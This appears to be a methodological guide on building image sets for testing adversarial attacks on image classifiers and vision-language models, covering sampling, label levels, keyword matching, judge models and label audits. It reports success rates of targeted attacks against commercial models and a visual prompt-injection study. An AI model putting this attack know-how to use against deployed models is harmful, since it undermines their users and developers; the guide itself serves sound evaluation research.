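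The licence matters because an attacked image is an altered copy of someone's photograph, and researchers who want others to check their results need permission to publish both versions. COCO lists a licence for each photograph. Some of these licences forbid sharing altered copies, so a builder should filter out those photographs before sampling. ImageNet's makers gathered its photographs from across the web and do not own the copyright. New annotations do not change that, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that ReImageNet has the same problem. A set can list web addresses instead of distributing the photographs, as the 2017 toolkit does, but it then loses images when their owners take them down.

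Resolution matters most for busy scenes. In the average ImageNet class, the labelled object fills 35.8% of the image, or about 32,000 pixels in a 299 × 299 file. COCO's objects tend to be smaller. A cup 60 pixels across in a 640-pixel-wide photograph shrinks to 28 pixels when the photograph is resized to a width of 299. Someone who checked the label on the original might not recognise the cup in the file the model receives, so the people who verify labels should look at the resized file.

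### Taking new photographs

New photographs solve the problem of exposure, at least until they are released. The builder can also settle the licence and size in advance, and compose each picture with one plain subject and no sign of the target object. A cheaper choice is to pick openly licensed images that researchers have not used much. A later section describes a set of bird and bicycle images taken from OpenImages, a large collection of this kind.

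New images do not solve the problem of labels if they keep the old class list. For ObjectNet, a carefully collected set from 2019, people photographed household objects at home, from assigned angles and against assigned backgrounds, so that a model could not rely on the usual setting. ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's own process. Volkov and colleagues examined both, along with four other sets that use ImageNet's classes, and estimate that labelling errors are 1.7 to 5.8 times as common in the six sets as in ImageNet.

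Some ImageNet classes overlap. It has both "laptop" and "notebook", for example, and new photographs of portable computers will not make the two easier to tell apart. It is better to choose a short list of everyday words first, as the COCO team did, and then look for photographs that fit them.

The labour is manageable for a small set. Lin and colleagues used over 70,000 hours of paid work on 328,000 images, or a little over 200 hours per 1,000. Most of that time went into outlining objects. Having eight people mark the categories in each image took about 60 hours per 1,000 images.

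The greater drawback of an entirely new set is that results on it cannot be compared with any published success rate. The problem arises even when a single class is replaced. Kisel and colleagues consider replacing ImageNet's badly skewed "planetarium" class, in which 34 of the 50 validation photographs show the same building in Buenos Aires. They note that better photographs would be easy to find, but that old and new results would no longer be comparable.

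Rerunning some well-known attacks on both the new set and the 1,000 practice images from 2017, with the same models and settings, would restore some comparability with earlier results. Suppose attack A scores 60% on the old images and 45% on the new ones, while attack B scores 50% and 38%. A still ranks above B, even though the percentages have changed. If the order changed too, earlier rankings of those attacks might depend on the old images.

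## Drawing the sample without favouring an attack

A collection such as ImageNet holds far more photographs than most researchers can feasibly attack, so they use a sample, often of 1,000. In the founding study of how much the sample matters, Ozbulak and colleagues attacked every suitable image in ImageNet's validation set, then worked out what smaller samples would have shown.

### How far random samples differ

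The suitable images were the 19,025 that all seven classifiers labelled correctly. The classifiers ranged from AlexNet, designed in 2012, to ViT-B and ViT-L, two vision transformers that were new in 2021. The team used three common attacks, computing them on each classifier and trying the results on the other six, which gave 42 combinations per image. PGD repeats the panda method in small steps, MI-FGSM adds momentum so that each step partly continues the earlier ones, and CW searches for a very small change that still causes an error.

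The 12.5-point gap is the difference between the highest and lowest success rates in 10,000 random draws of 1,000 images. The detailed results include a slightly larger gap. PGD images computed on AlexNet fooled SqueezeNet, another old classifier, 41.2% of the time in the lowest draw and 54.8% in the highest.

The average size of the change also varied between draws, because the team saved the smallest change that fooled each model. One attack can therefore seem gentler than another because of the photographs it was tested on. Between extreme draws, the average of the largest pixel change differed by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, half the usual limit of 16. The average L2 norm, which combines the changes to all the pixels, differed by up to 1.01, compared with typical PGD averages of around 7.

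Chance alone accounts for most of the 12.5 points. At a success rate near 48%, the standard error of a random sample of 1,000 (its typical distance from the true rate) is about 1.5 points. Among 10,000 such samples, the highest and lowest should each lie nearly four standard errors from the true rate, which puts them about 12 points apart. Two ordinary samples would differ by less than 4.3 points 95% of the time. An honest random draw of 1,000 is therefore fairly safe, but non-random samples are riskier because individual images differ enormously.

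### Fragile and stubborn images

Ozbulak and colleagues call an image unsuitable for testing if it is unusually easy or hard to turn into a successful attack. Averaged over the three attacks, 1,743 images fooled the second model in more than 25 of the 42 combinations, and 585 did so in fewer than 5. Finding them by attacking every image takes a lot of computing, so the team tried two checks that need less.

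The first is the noise test, which marked about half of the images as fragile. PGD images computed on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 on 44% of the fragile images and 14% of the rest. But each image was tested up to eleven times with one type of noise, and it counted as fragile if any of the seven models changed its prediction. That noise changed SqueezeNet's prediction on 36% of images and ViT-B's on 3%. The published list of fragile images therefore consists largely of images on which noise changes older models' predictions.

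The second check divides a classifier's second-highest probability by its highest. A classifier that gives "otter" 50% and "beaver" 45% has a ratio of 0.9, and one that gives them 98% and 1% has a ratio of about 0.01. Images with high ratios were much easier to attack. These are the average success rates for attacks computed on ViT-L and tested on AlexNet:

| Attack | Tenth of images with the lowest ratios | All images | Tenth with the highest ratios |
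|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.0% | 12.5% | 62.4% |
| PGD | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 80.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |

MI-FGSM leads PGD by 11 points on the easy images and by 79 on the hard ones. The three attacks rank in the same order on both groups, as they do for the six other pairs of models with detailed results. So if both attacks are tested on the same biased sample, the bias may distort the size of a lead without reversing it. Testing each attack on a different sample is worse, because PGD scores higher on the easy images than MI-FGSM does on the hard ones.

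Ozbulak and colleagues suggest leaving out both extremes, and report that this cut the largest gap between random draws from 12.5 points to 7.6. The size of the improvement is puzzling, because when an attack either succeeds or fails on each image, the spread between random draws depends almost entirely on the success rate and the number of images. Dropping the top and bottom quarters moved PGD's average in the table only from 34.2% to 30.1%, so the gap should have stayed above 10 points. Trimming also makes the set depend on particular models' confidence, and a larger random sample is a more reliable way to get stable results.

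Images also differ greatly in how easily newer attacks fool newer models. *OTI* (Liang, Liu and Pun, 2026) scores a photograph by adding up the strength of the edges inside its subject and dividing by the size of the whole picture. Photographs with small or smooth subjects score low and were easier to attack. Attacks generally succeeded more often on underwater photographs of sturgeon, in which the fish is faint, than on clear ones taken above the surface. The tests covered recent classifiers, including some trained to resist attack.

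However, Liang and colleagues score by the raw rule. They note that small, faint subjects are hard to classify, so errors made before the attack may explain part of the difference.

### Choosing easy images on purpose

Researchers have good reasons to study which images are easy to attack, such as training models on their weak points. A team could use the same methods to pick images that make its attack look more effective than it is.

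In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) define an image's attackability as the smallest change that alters a model's answer. An image is "attackable" if that change falls below a strict threshold, and "robust" if it exceeds a threshold nearly eight times as high. They trained small detectors on three classifiers, then used the detectors to predict which images would be attackable on all three and on a fourth classifier not used in training.

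On CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 classes, the detectors scored 0.831 for finding attackable images, on a measure that combines missed images and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The three known classifiers' confidence alone scored 0.827, so sorting photographs by an ordinary model's confidence finds attackable images almost as well. For robust images the detectors were far better, scoring 0.565 against 0.074 for confidence.

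Images that are easy for one attack are also mostly easy for others. Raina and Gales ranked images by how much the single-step panda method had to change them, then ranked them again using five other attacks. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, where 1 means identical order. This limits how far a shared set can favour one attack over another, at least among attacks that have full access to the model. It also means that a team could choose its images with an old attack that takes little computation and still benefit when it ran its new one.

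A report can be dishonest even if every sentence in it is true. In the PGD example above, a team could sort the images by ratio, attack the top tenth and report 88% success on "ImageNet images that every model classified correctly", although the rate for all such images is 34%. Someone promoting a defence could choose images from the other end of the ranking and report 2%.

Researchers could choose images that favour an attack even if they had not yet run it. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) studies attacks that stop an object detector from detecting people, and estimates the effort each will need from the detector's response to the clean image. Readers therefore need to know the pool of photographs, the rule for drawing from it and the resulting list of files.

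### Keeping only what every model gets right

Many studies keep only the images that every model classifies correctly, so that every image can be used with every model. A single weak model can exclude an image, so the remaining images are those that were easy for the models of a particular time. Ozbulak and colleagues, who used this filter, call their test a best-case analysis for this reason. Such images are probably harder to attack than average.

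Suppose an attack fools a model on 30% of the images that AlexNet classifies correctly and on 60% of those that only newer classifiers get right. A study that keeps only images classified correctly by a set of models including AlexNet will report a success rate of 30%. If another study filters with only newer classifiers and ends up with equal numbers of both kinds of image, it will report 45% for the same attack on the same model, even though both studies describe their images as "correctly classified by all models".

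The filter can also bias a comparison between models. If a builder filters with seven older classifiers and later tests an eighth, the filter has removed the images that are hard for the seven but not those that are hard for the eighth. The eighth may then look easier to attack.

It is better to draw the sample without consulting any model, record each model's answers on the clean images and apply the eligibility rule when scoring. This requires extra photographs. To have about 1,000 eligible images for a model that is right 80% of the time, the builder needs to draw 1,250.

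The builder should then freeze the list before anyone runs an attack on it. Otherwise a team can keep drawing samples until one gives the result it wants. If an attack's true success rate is 60%, the best of 20 random samples of 100 images will show about 69% on average, and the best of 20 samples of 1,000 about 63%. Publishing the seed, the number that makes a random draw repeatable, does not prevent this, because a team can try 20 seeds and publish only the one it prefers.

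### Balance across classes

ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs in each of its 1,000 classes. A random draw of 1,000 images would miss about 360 classes and take two or more images from about 260 others. Drawing one image per class avoids this. Filtering afterwards upsets the balance, since it removes more images from the classes that are hard for models to classify.

An equal number of images per class does not guarantee a balanced range of subjects. With one image per class, 120 of the 1,000 photographs would show dogs, each labelled with its breed. Ozbulak and colleagues found that many attacked images were misclassified into a class similar to the original, such as one brown breed mistaken for another. Any misclassification counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so a set with many closely related classes makes such an attack look stronger.

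A builder who labels with everyday words can avoid much of the problem by choosing, say, 50 words and drawing 20 photographs for each. A change from one breed to another then no longer counts as an error. Once people have graded the images, the builder can add quotas for the difficulty tiers in the same way.

### Pairing each image with a target

For targeted attacks, the builder must also choose a target for each image, which is a class for a classifier and often a second photograph for a vision-language model. Wang and colleagues use the target labels that come with the 2017 competition set, so anyone can use the same pairs of images and targets.

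Ozbulak and colleagues chose target classes at random, but if an attack failed, they picked another class and tried again, up to five times. This did limited harm in their study, which counted any wrong answer as a successful transfer, but it would be a serious flaw in a targeted comparison. If the attempts were independent, an attack that reaches a random target 20% of the time would reach at least one of five targets 67% of the time.

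Random pairs of images and targets are hard to manipulate if the builder draws them only once, but they mix easy and difficult tasks. Turning a cat into a lynx is probably easier than turning it into a kettle, because a classifier already gives "lynx" some probability. When answers are free text and the pair is similar, a description of the clean image may already partly fit the target.

The tests by Zhao and colleagues, who drew 100 pairs at random from the 2017 set, show signs of this. Against GPT-6 Astra, an older attack called AttackVLM succeeded on 1% of pairs according to the judge model, but on 14% when matching a quarter of the target's keywords counted as success. Some of those matches probably occurred because the paired photographs already had keywords in common, which a baseline with no attack would reveal.

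A good set could give each image two fixed targets, one similar and one distant, with results reported separately for each. If each image has only one target, a distant one that is absent from the photograph gives the clearest result.

The pairs must be published as an explicit list, because two folders of numbered files can be matched differently depending on whether they are sorted numerically or alphabetically. Alphabetical order puts image 10 before image 2. The code for an earlier attack, SSA-CWA, reads its files in that order, so Zhao and colleagues took care to score each output against the target it was made for. Otherwise, they would have scored most of that attack's successes as failures.

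### How many images are enough

For a random sample of n images and a success rate p, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At a success rate of 60% it works out as follows:

| Images | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points |
| 250 | ±6.1 points |
| 500 | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 2,500 | ±1.9 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The n in the formula is the number of images that count towards the rate, so 1,000 photographs of which 800 are eligible give ±3.4 points. Dividing a set of 1,000 into four equal tiers gives ±6.1 for each tier. (The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where the uncertainty is lopsided. For 97 successes in 100, a better method gives a range of about 91.5% to 99%.)

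Tests on commercial models often use only 100 images. Zhao and colleagues follow two earlier studies in using 100, though they add a check on 1,000. With 100 images, their 60% success rate against GPT-6 Astra is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%. A sample this size is enough to show an improvement on the previous version of their attack, which scored 40%, but not to separate that version from a rival, FOA-Attack, which scored 44%. Even a paired test, which compares two attacks image by image, could not establish a lead of four images in 100.

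The margin covers only the chance involved in which photographs are drawn. Commercial models can also answer the same question differently each time, and their developers update them. Zhao and colleagues report 60%, 68% and 69% in different experiments for the same attack on GPT-6 Astra, with what appear to be the same settings. For a sister model, GPT-6 Luna, the corresponding figures are 76%, 58% and 72%. Adding photographs would not remove this variation. Researchers can measure it by generating the attacked images more than once, sending each to the model several times and recording the dates.

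## Writing one-word labels and matching answers to them

Several different free-text answers can be correct for the same image. Given a photograph of a dog on a sofa, one vision-language model might answer "dog", another "golden retriever" and a third "a puppy asleep on the couch". Before anyone can score an attack on it, the image set's builder has to choose the photograph's truth label, decide which other answers count as correct, and settle how to compare a model's answer with them.

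### How specific the word should be

"Animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" are all correct labels for a photograph of a golden retriever. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people naming a picture overwhelmingly choose a name like "dog", which is neither very general nor very specific. She called this level of naming the basic level. People are also quicker to confirm that a picture shows a dog than that it shows an animal or a golden retriever. Rosch proposed that this is because members of a basic category have a lot in common and differ clearly from members of neighbouring categories. For example, chairs share a shape, parts and a use, while pieces of furniture in general share very little. Kitchen chairs have only slightly more in common than chairs do.

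Psychologists later found exceptions. People usually call a penguin a "penguin", not a "bird", because it is an unusual bird. Dog and bird experts identify animals by breed or species about as quickly as by basic name.

Basic names make good truth labels because most people give them unprompted and can check them without specialist knowledge. The builder should choose the word by looking at the picture, so a sparrow gets "bird" and a penguin gets "penguin".

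The level of the label determines which answers count as errors. Suppose an answer is right if it means the same as the truth label or names a kind of it:

| Model's answer | Label "animal" | Label "dog" | Label "golden retriever" |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | right | wrong | wrong |
| dog | right | right | wrong |
| golden retriever | right | right | right |
| Labrador | right | right | wrong |
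| cat | right | wrong | wrong |
| sofa | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Suppose someone attacks 100 photographs of golden retrievers that the model had named correctly by breed. Afterwards 30 answers are unchanged, 40 name other dog breeds, 20 name other animals and 10 name things that are not animals. The attack's success rate is 70% with breed labels, 30% with the label "dog" and 10% with the label "animal". All three figures are accurate, but only the 30% figure supports a claim that the model no longer recognises a dog.

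The prompt should ask for a name as specific as the label. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested how well vision-language models name ImageNet photographs. When the models could answer freely, the researchers told them to give the most specific name possible and avoid generic words like "dog". That suits ImageNet, which has 120 dog breeds, though Qwen3-VL once answered "Brooklyn bridge" for a photograph that annotators had labelled "suspension bridge". For a set with basic-level labels, the prompt should instead ask for one everyday word for the main object.

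### Synonyms, overlapping classes and other objects

Even a basic name has synonyms, and most photographs show more than one thing. Kisel and colleagues deal with both by building an accepted label set for each image i:

L*ᵢ = Lᵢ ∪ { b : {a, b} ∈ E for some a in Lᵢ }

Here Lᵢ is the set of labels that annotators gave the image, and E is a list of pairs of classes that the researchers treat as interchangeable. The accepted set L* contains every label in Lᵢ, plus any class that E pairs with one of them. If the annotators marked a laptop and a desk, and E pairs "laptop" with "notebook computer", then L* contains "laptop", "notebook computer" and "desk". An answer is correct if it is in L*. Under the conditional rule, an untargeted attack therefore succeeds only if the clean answer is in L* and the attacked answer is not.

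The pairs in E are there for different reasons. "Cassette player" and "tape player" are near-synonyms. "Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are paired because of a mistake in ImageNet. WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that ImageNet class show sunglasses. "Bookstore" and "library" mean different things, but a photograph taken inside one could often be of the other unless it shows something like a cash register.

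This formula is too permissive for free-text answers in two ways. It applies each pair to every image in the two classes, so "bookstore" would count as correct even for a building with "Public Library" carved over the door. In a set of 1,000 images, people can instead write the accepted answers for each photograph. The pairs also work in both directions, which suits synonyms but not labels at different levels of detail. Accepting "dog" for a golden retriever would also mean accepting "golden retriever" for any dog.

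Some words also have more than one meaning. "Polecat" means a skunk in some varieties of English, and Americans may use "weasel" for the whole family that includes minks and ferrets. A short definition beside each label shows which meaning the builder intended.

When Kisel and colleagues gave the models a list of classes, they asked for the main object but accepted any object that the annotators had marked. That is lenient but reasonable for measuring accuracy. In an attack test, however, if the answer changes from "dog" to "sofa", it is still true of the photograph, but the model no longer names the subject. If the set lists names for the subject separately from names for other objects, readers can calculate both the rate of false answers and the rate of answers that miss the subject. For an attack that produces 25 false answers and 10 true answers about the background on 100 eligible images,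 these rates are 25% and 35%.

The choice of accepted labels can affect one model's accuracy more than another's. Kisel and colleagues re-annotated 31,250 images from 625 ImageNet classes. When they replaced the original single labels with the new ones, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while the accuracy of EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet, went from 90.1% to 90.0%. Part of GPT-4o's gain may be automatic, because the new scoring counts any answer as correct on the 4.3% of images that show nothing from ImageNet's classes. An attack study should drop these images, because every model would get them right both before and after the attack, and even a perfect attack would score only 95.7%.

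### Matching a free-text answer to the label

The simplest matching method is text inclusion, which searches the answer for the label. With the label "dog", this counts "a golden retriever asleep on the couch" as wrong and "a hot dog on a plate" as right. Adding "golden retriever" to the accepted terms fixes the first error but not the second, and no builder can foresee every phrase.

Another method matches each answer to the class name closest in meaning. The researcher runs the answer and every class name through a text encoder, a model that turns phrases into lists of numbers, with similar lists for phrases of similar meaning. The researcher then picks the class whose list is closest to the answer's. If the classes were 50 everyday words, "A golden retriever asleep on the couch" would probably be matched to "dog".

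Kisel and colleagues measured how much the method matters. They first gave each model all 1,000 class names, told it to choose one, and counted only exact matches, ignoring capital letters. They then rescored the same answers by moving any that were not on the list to the nearest class name. In a separate test the models answered freely, without a list. These are the percentages correct on the re-annotated images:

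| Model | List given, exact match | List given, nearest name | Free answer, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 82.4 | 77.6 |

LLaVA-OneVision gained 10 points from the rescoring alone. Of its original answers, 27% were not on the list, often because they gave only part of a class name, compared with less than 1% for InternVL3.5. The ranking also changes, with InternVL3.5 one point ahead of Qwen3-VL under exact matching but 8.5 points behind it on free answers. However, that comparison changes the question as well as the matching.

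Earlier studies had found that models do worse when they answer freely than when they choose from a list. Kisel and colleagues found the opposite for two of their four models, so they attribute the earlier result to scoring by text inclusion. That explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by rescoring their own free answers that way.

Scores from nearest-name matching depend heavily on the encoder. The same free answers from Qwen3-VL scored from 65.7% to 76.7%, depending on which of three encoders was used and whether the class names were encoded alone or inside short template sentences. The table uses the encoder that gave each model its best result, so its figures for free answers are slightly inflated. An attack set should specify one encoder and one set of templates in advance. Otherwise, a team could try several and report the most favourable result.

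The method also assigns a class to answers that name nothing. About 6% of GPT-4o's off-list answers were some form of "I don't know", and the nearest class name to that is meaningless. Attacked images produce many such answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined failed targeted attacks and found that the share of vague descriptions, with words like "blurry" or "abstract", ranged from 6% to 76% depending on the attack and the model. If the matcher turns "a blurry abstract pattern" into "curtain", an untargeted attack is credited with a success it may not deserve. Counting vague answers and refusals as a separate outcome is clearer.

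Even under the conditional rule, a poor matcher can make a harmless attack appear to succeed. Suppose the matcher rejects 5% of correct answers because of their wording, and a weak attack changes how the model phrases its answers but not what it recognises. Among 900 images whose clean answers matched, about 45 of the reworded answers will be rejected, so the attack will score 5%. Repeating the clean image will not reveal this if the model always gives the same answer for the same file. Adding random noise of the same size as the attack probably will, because it can change the wording without being designed to change the meaning.

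How researchers send the images can also change the answers. When Kisel and colleagues sent ten photographs per request, grouping them by original class raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original labels from 75.8% to 86.0%, because the models tended to give a whole group the same answer. Image sets often keep each class in its own folder, so sending files in folder order could easily inflate accuracy in the same way. Sending one image per request avoids this.

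### Multiple choice

Multiple choice removes the matching problem, since the model only has to pick a letter. But the result depends on the wrong options, called distractors. Kisel and colleagues tested this on 625 images, one per class, using the original ImageNet labels as the correct answers:

| Wrong options | GPT-4o | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|
| Three random classes | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Three classes with similar names | 95.9% | 88.6% |
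| Three classes that EVA-02 confuses with the right one | 90.7% | 79.9% |
| All 999 other classes | 74.7% | 42.6% |

The two models look equally good with random distractors but are 32 points apart on the full list. In the last row, the models also had to write the class name exactly, which accounts for some of the fall. Similar names do not always make hard distractors. The method paired "lens cap" with "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which are all easy to tell from a lens cap in a photograph.

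Easy distractors can also hide wrong labels. The annotators had rejected the original label on 88 of the 625 images, but GPT-4o still chose that label almost every time when the other three options were random, presumably because it fit the image better than they did.

In a multiple-choice question, random distractors would make an untargeted attack look weak. If an attacked cat looks to the model like a lynx, and the options are "cat", "bus", "piano" and "kettle", the model will probably still choose "cat". With "lynx" among the options, the same image would count as a success. Multiple choice makes a targeted attack look stronger, because the question suggests the target and a model that guesses will pick it a quarter of the time. Multiple choice is therefore useful for comparing attacks only if the set fixes the options for every image, and even then the success rate applies only to those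 options.

### Keyword lists

One word says little about a scene. For targeted attacks that aim to make a model describe a second photograph, Li and colleagues introduced the keyword matching rate. They wrote several keywords by hand for each target photograph, such as "kid, eating, cake". A judge model, GPT-4o, then searched the description of the attacked image for each keyword and accepted words with similar meanings, such as "chew" for "bite". The score for one image is

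matching rate = keywords found / keywords written

and the attack succeeds if this reaches a threshold of 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. They also reviewed 20% of the judge model's outputs by hand to check that they were consistent. Anyone using the measure would want to know how often the reviewers agreed with the judge, because agreement tells readers how far to trust the other 80%.

The thresholds mean different things for different images, because the lists vary in length. In the later work by Zhao and colleagues, the usual length was one to four words. If "reaches" means "is at least", these are the numbers of keywords that must match:

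| Keywords written | Needed at 0.25 | Needed at 0.5 | Needed at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If a photograph has only one keyword, matching it meets every threshold, from the loosest to the strictest. Shorter keyword lists will therefore raise the success rate at 1.0 even if the attack is unchanged. The wording of the rule also affects how many matches are needed. Li and colleagues describe the middle threshold as more than half of the keywords, so both words on a two-word list must match, whereas "at least half" would require only one. Zhao and colleagues require the match rate to exceed the threshold, which is impossible at 1.0. Publishing the required number of matches for each image would remove this ambiguity.

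In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report a stronger variant of their attack on GPT-6 Astra. It succeeded on 82% of image pairs at the 0.25 threshold, 62% at 0.5 and 29% at 1.0. It succeeded on 73% by judged similarity, which compares whole descriptions.

AttackVLM's matches at the loosest threshold looked partly accidental, and results across several attacks support this. All three tested versions of AttackVLM and a newer attack, SGHA-Attack, have judged success rates of 0–2% on GPT-6 Astra but match at least one keyword on 13–17% of pairs. These matches look much more like chance than partial success, because a larger perturbation budget should help an attack that partly works, and here it made little difference. One version of AttackVLM matched on 12% of pairs at a budget of 4 and 14% at budgets of 8 and 16, and on Grok 4.7 it stayed at 13% at all three budgets.

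A clean control, which checks descriptions of the unaltered photographs against the same keywords, would show whether the weak attacks had any effect. If about 14% of these descriptions also match, the weak attacks had no measurable effect. Comparing the results pair by pair would also distinguish an attack that matches on 14 pairs, 13 of which already matched without it, from one that matches on 14 new pairs. A second control would score each description of an attacked image against the keywords of a different, randomly chosen target, to show how often common words such as "person" or "outdoors" match regardless of the target.

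The correction matters most for weak attacks, as it did for the raw rule. If the do-nothing baseline were 14%, the 82% rate would become about 79% of the pairs that had no match beforehand. SSA-CWA's rate would drop from 23% to about 10%, close to its 11% under the judge model.

### Judged similarity

Judged similarity uses no keywords. The model under attack describes both the attacked image and the target photograph, and a judge model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The reference answer is the attacked model's own description of the target, so it differs between models and may be wrong.

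Li and colleagues count any score above 0.3 as a success. They instruct the judge to give 0.3 to 0.5 when two descriptions differ but share a general theme, and to score higher only when both describe the same subject. An attack that aims for a child eating cake could therefore succeed with "a family at a dinner table".

They also report results at stricter cut-offs, for their own attack (M-Attack) and a rival called AnyAttack, on 1,000 images:

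| Cut-off | GPT-4o: AnyAttack | GPT-4o: M-Attack | Claude 3.5: AnyAttack | Claude 3.5: M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.4 or 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.6 or 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeds about twice as often as AnyAttack at a cut-off of 0.3 and more than seven times as often at 0.4. On Claude 3.5, the leading attack changes, but the differences are small. The rates at 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, as are those at 0.6 and 0.7, which suggests that the judge gave only a few different scores. Moving the cut-off may therefore leave the result unchanged or shift it by 25 points.

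The cut-off also differs between studies. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, follow the same procedure but require a score above 0.5. For M-Attack on GPT-4o, the higher cut-off alone would cut the rate from 86.8% to 61.4%. Yuan and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge, while Zhao and colleagues use GPT-6.1 Sol and keep the cut-off of 0.3. All three studies call the result an attack success rate. Yuan and colleagues also report the average similarity score, which needs no cut-off. Publishing the score for every image would let readers apply their own cut-off.

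### Checking the judge against people

People need to check a judge model before others rely on its decisions. They usually give the same answers to the judge and to a person and count how often the two agree. This agreement rate can be misleading when successes are rare. Zhao and colleagues compared keywords written by people with keywords written by GPT-6 Astra, and the two led to the same decision for 92%, 87% and 93% of images at the three thresholds. But most of the attacks rarely match every keyword, so a rule that always answered "no" would also agree with the human keywords most of the time at the strictest threshold.

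Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two judges agree on 93% of images. If each calls half of the images successes, κ is 0.86. If each calls only 5% successes, κ is 0.26, because two judges who both say "no" nearly all the time would agree on about 90% by luck.

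*VisInject* reports the agreement between its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a second labeller on the judge's two grades, with a kappa of 0.77 for control and 0.64 for damage. Both count as substantial agreement by the usual convention. The second labeller was another model, Claude Opus 4.7, although *VisInject* presents the comparison as a calibration against a human. The figures therefore show that two language models tend to agree, possibly in their mistakes as well, but not how well either agrees with people.

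The sample also has few examples that contain target content. The judge found it in only 50 of 6,615 pairs of answers, or 0.76%, so a random 100 would contain about one. The researchers added ten known examples by hand, and the κ of 0.77 must depend largely on those. When successes are this rare, even a good judge can report more false successes than true ones. A judge that wrongly reported target content in 1% of the other pairs would add about 66 false successes to 50 true ones.

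In the same data, the result depends greatly on what the judge has to decide. A simple text comparison found that 66.4% of answers had changed, and the judge considered the change substantial or complete in 46.6%. Only two answers contained the exact target phrase or something very close to it.

To calibrate a judge against people, a builder could have two or more people score a few hundred answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, with extra answers from the cases that the judge called successes. This gives the judge's false-positive rate, the share of failures it calls successes, and its miss rate, the share of successes it overlooks. A standard correction then estimates the true success rate:

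true rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

With a 5% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate, a judged rate of 60% corrects to about 65% and a judged rate of 10% corrects to about 6%, so the judge understates the gap between the strong attack and the weak one. The error rates may also differ between attacks, for instance if one produces more vague descriptions, so the sample should include answers from each.

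The builder should keep the judge's outputs as well. *VisInject* publishes every response from its judge, so anyone can reproduce the scores exactly without running the model. *VisInject* estimates that running the judge again would change about 5% of the individual verdicts.

### One word, several keywords or a caption

One-word labels are the easiest to check because a person can verify them at a glance and most answers can be matched without a judge model. They work for both classifiers and vision-language models. They also keep the claim narrow, for example that the model identified the dog before the attack but not afterwards.

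A one-word label covers only part of an image. Suppose the label is "child" and the photograph shows a child eating cake. If an attack makes the model describe a child holding a knife, the meaning has changed completely, but the attack counts as a failure because the answer still contains "child". If the label were a list of "child", "eating" and "cake", two of the three words would be missing from the answer. A full caption could also cover the colour of the cake and the people in the background, but then someone has to decide which details matter, which in practice means using a judge model and a cut-off.

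Longer records also take more work. Li and colleagues wrote keywords for 100 images but found it too laborious to do the same for 1,000, so they used judged similarity for the larger test. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the keywords for 900 of their 1,000 targets. On the 100 targets that also had human keywords, the choice between human and model keywords changed an attack's overall success rate by up to 9 points.

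For untargeted attacks on photographs with one clear subject, a one-word label with a carefully written set of accepted answers is probably enough, because the question is only whether the model still recognises the subject. A targeted attack that tries to impose a whole scene needs more than one word. In the test on GPT-6 Astra, 53% of the descriptions contained some but not all of the target's keywords. With a one-word target label, each of those would count as a success or a failure depending on which word the builder chose.

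## Verifying labels with people

Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Of the mislabelled images, 1,886 (3.8% of all the images) show nothing from the 1,000 classes. The other 4,150 (8.3%) show at least one object from the classes, but not the one in the label. For example, one image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

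Several labels are valid for 16,666 of the images (33.3%). For 15,279 of these, the original label is one of the valid ones, so it is correct but incomplete.

A random draw of 1,000 validation images would therefore include about 120 wrong labels, enough to distort an attack's success rate. People need to check the labels before anyone attacks the images, and how they check affects how many mistakes they find.

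### Why audits of ImageNet disagree

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) first estimated that 5.8% of labels were wrong. They used a classifier to flag 5,440 suspicious labels, then asked five crowd workers per image whether it matched the recorded label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. This method cannot find wrong labels that the classifier did not flag, so experts also reviewed a sample that included one unflagged image from each class. They found fault with 16% of the unflagged labels in the sample, which raised the overall estimate to nearly 20%.

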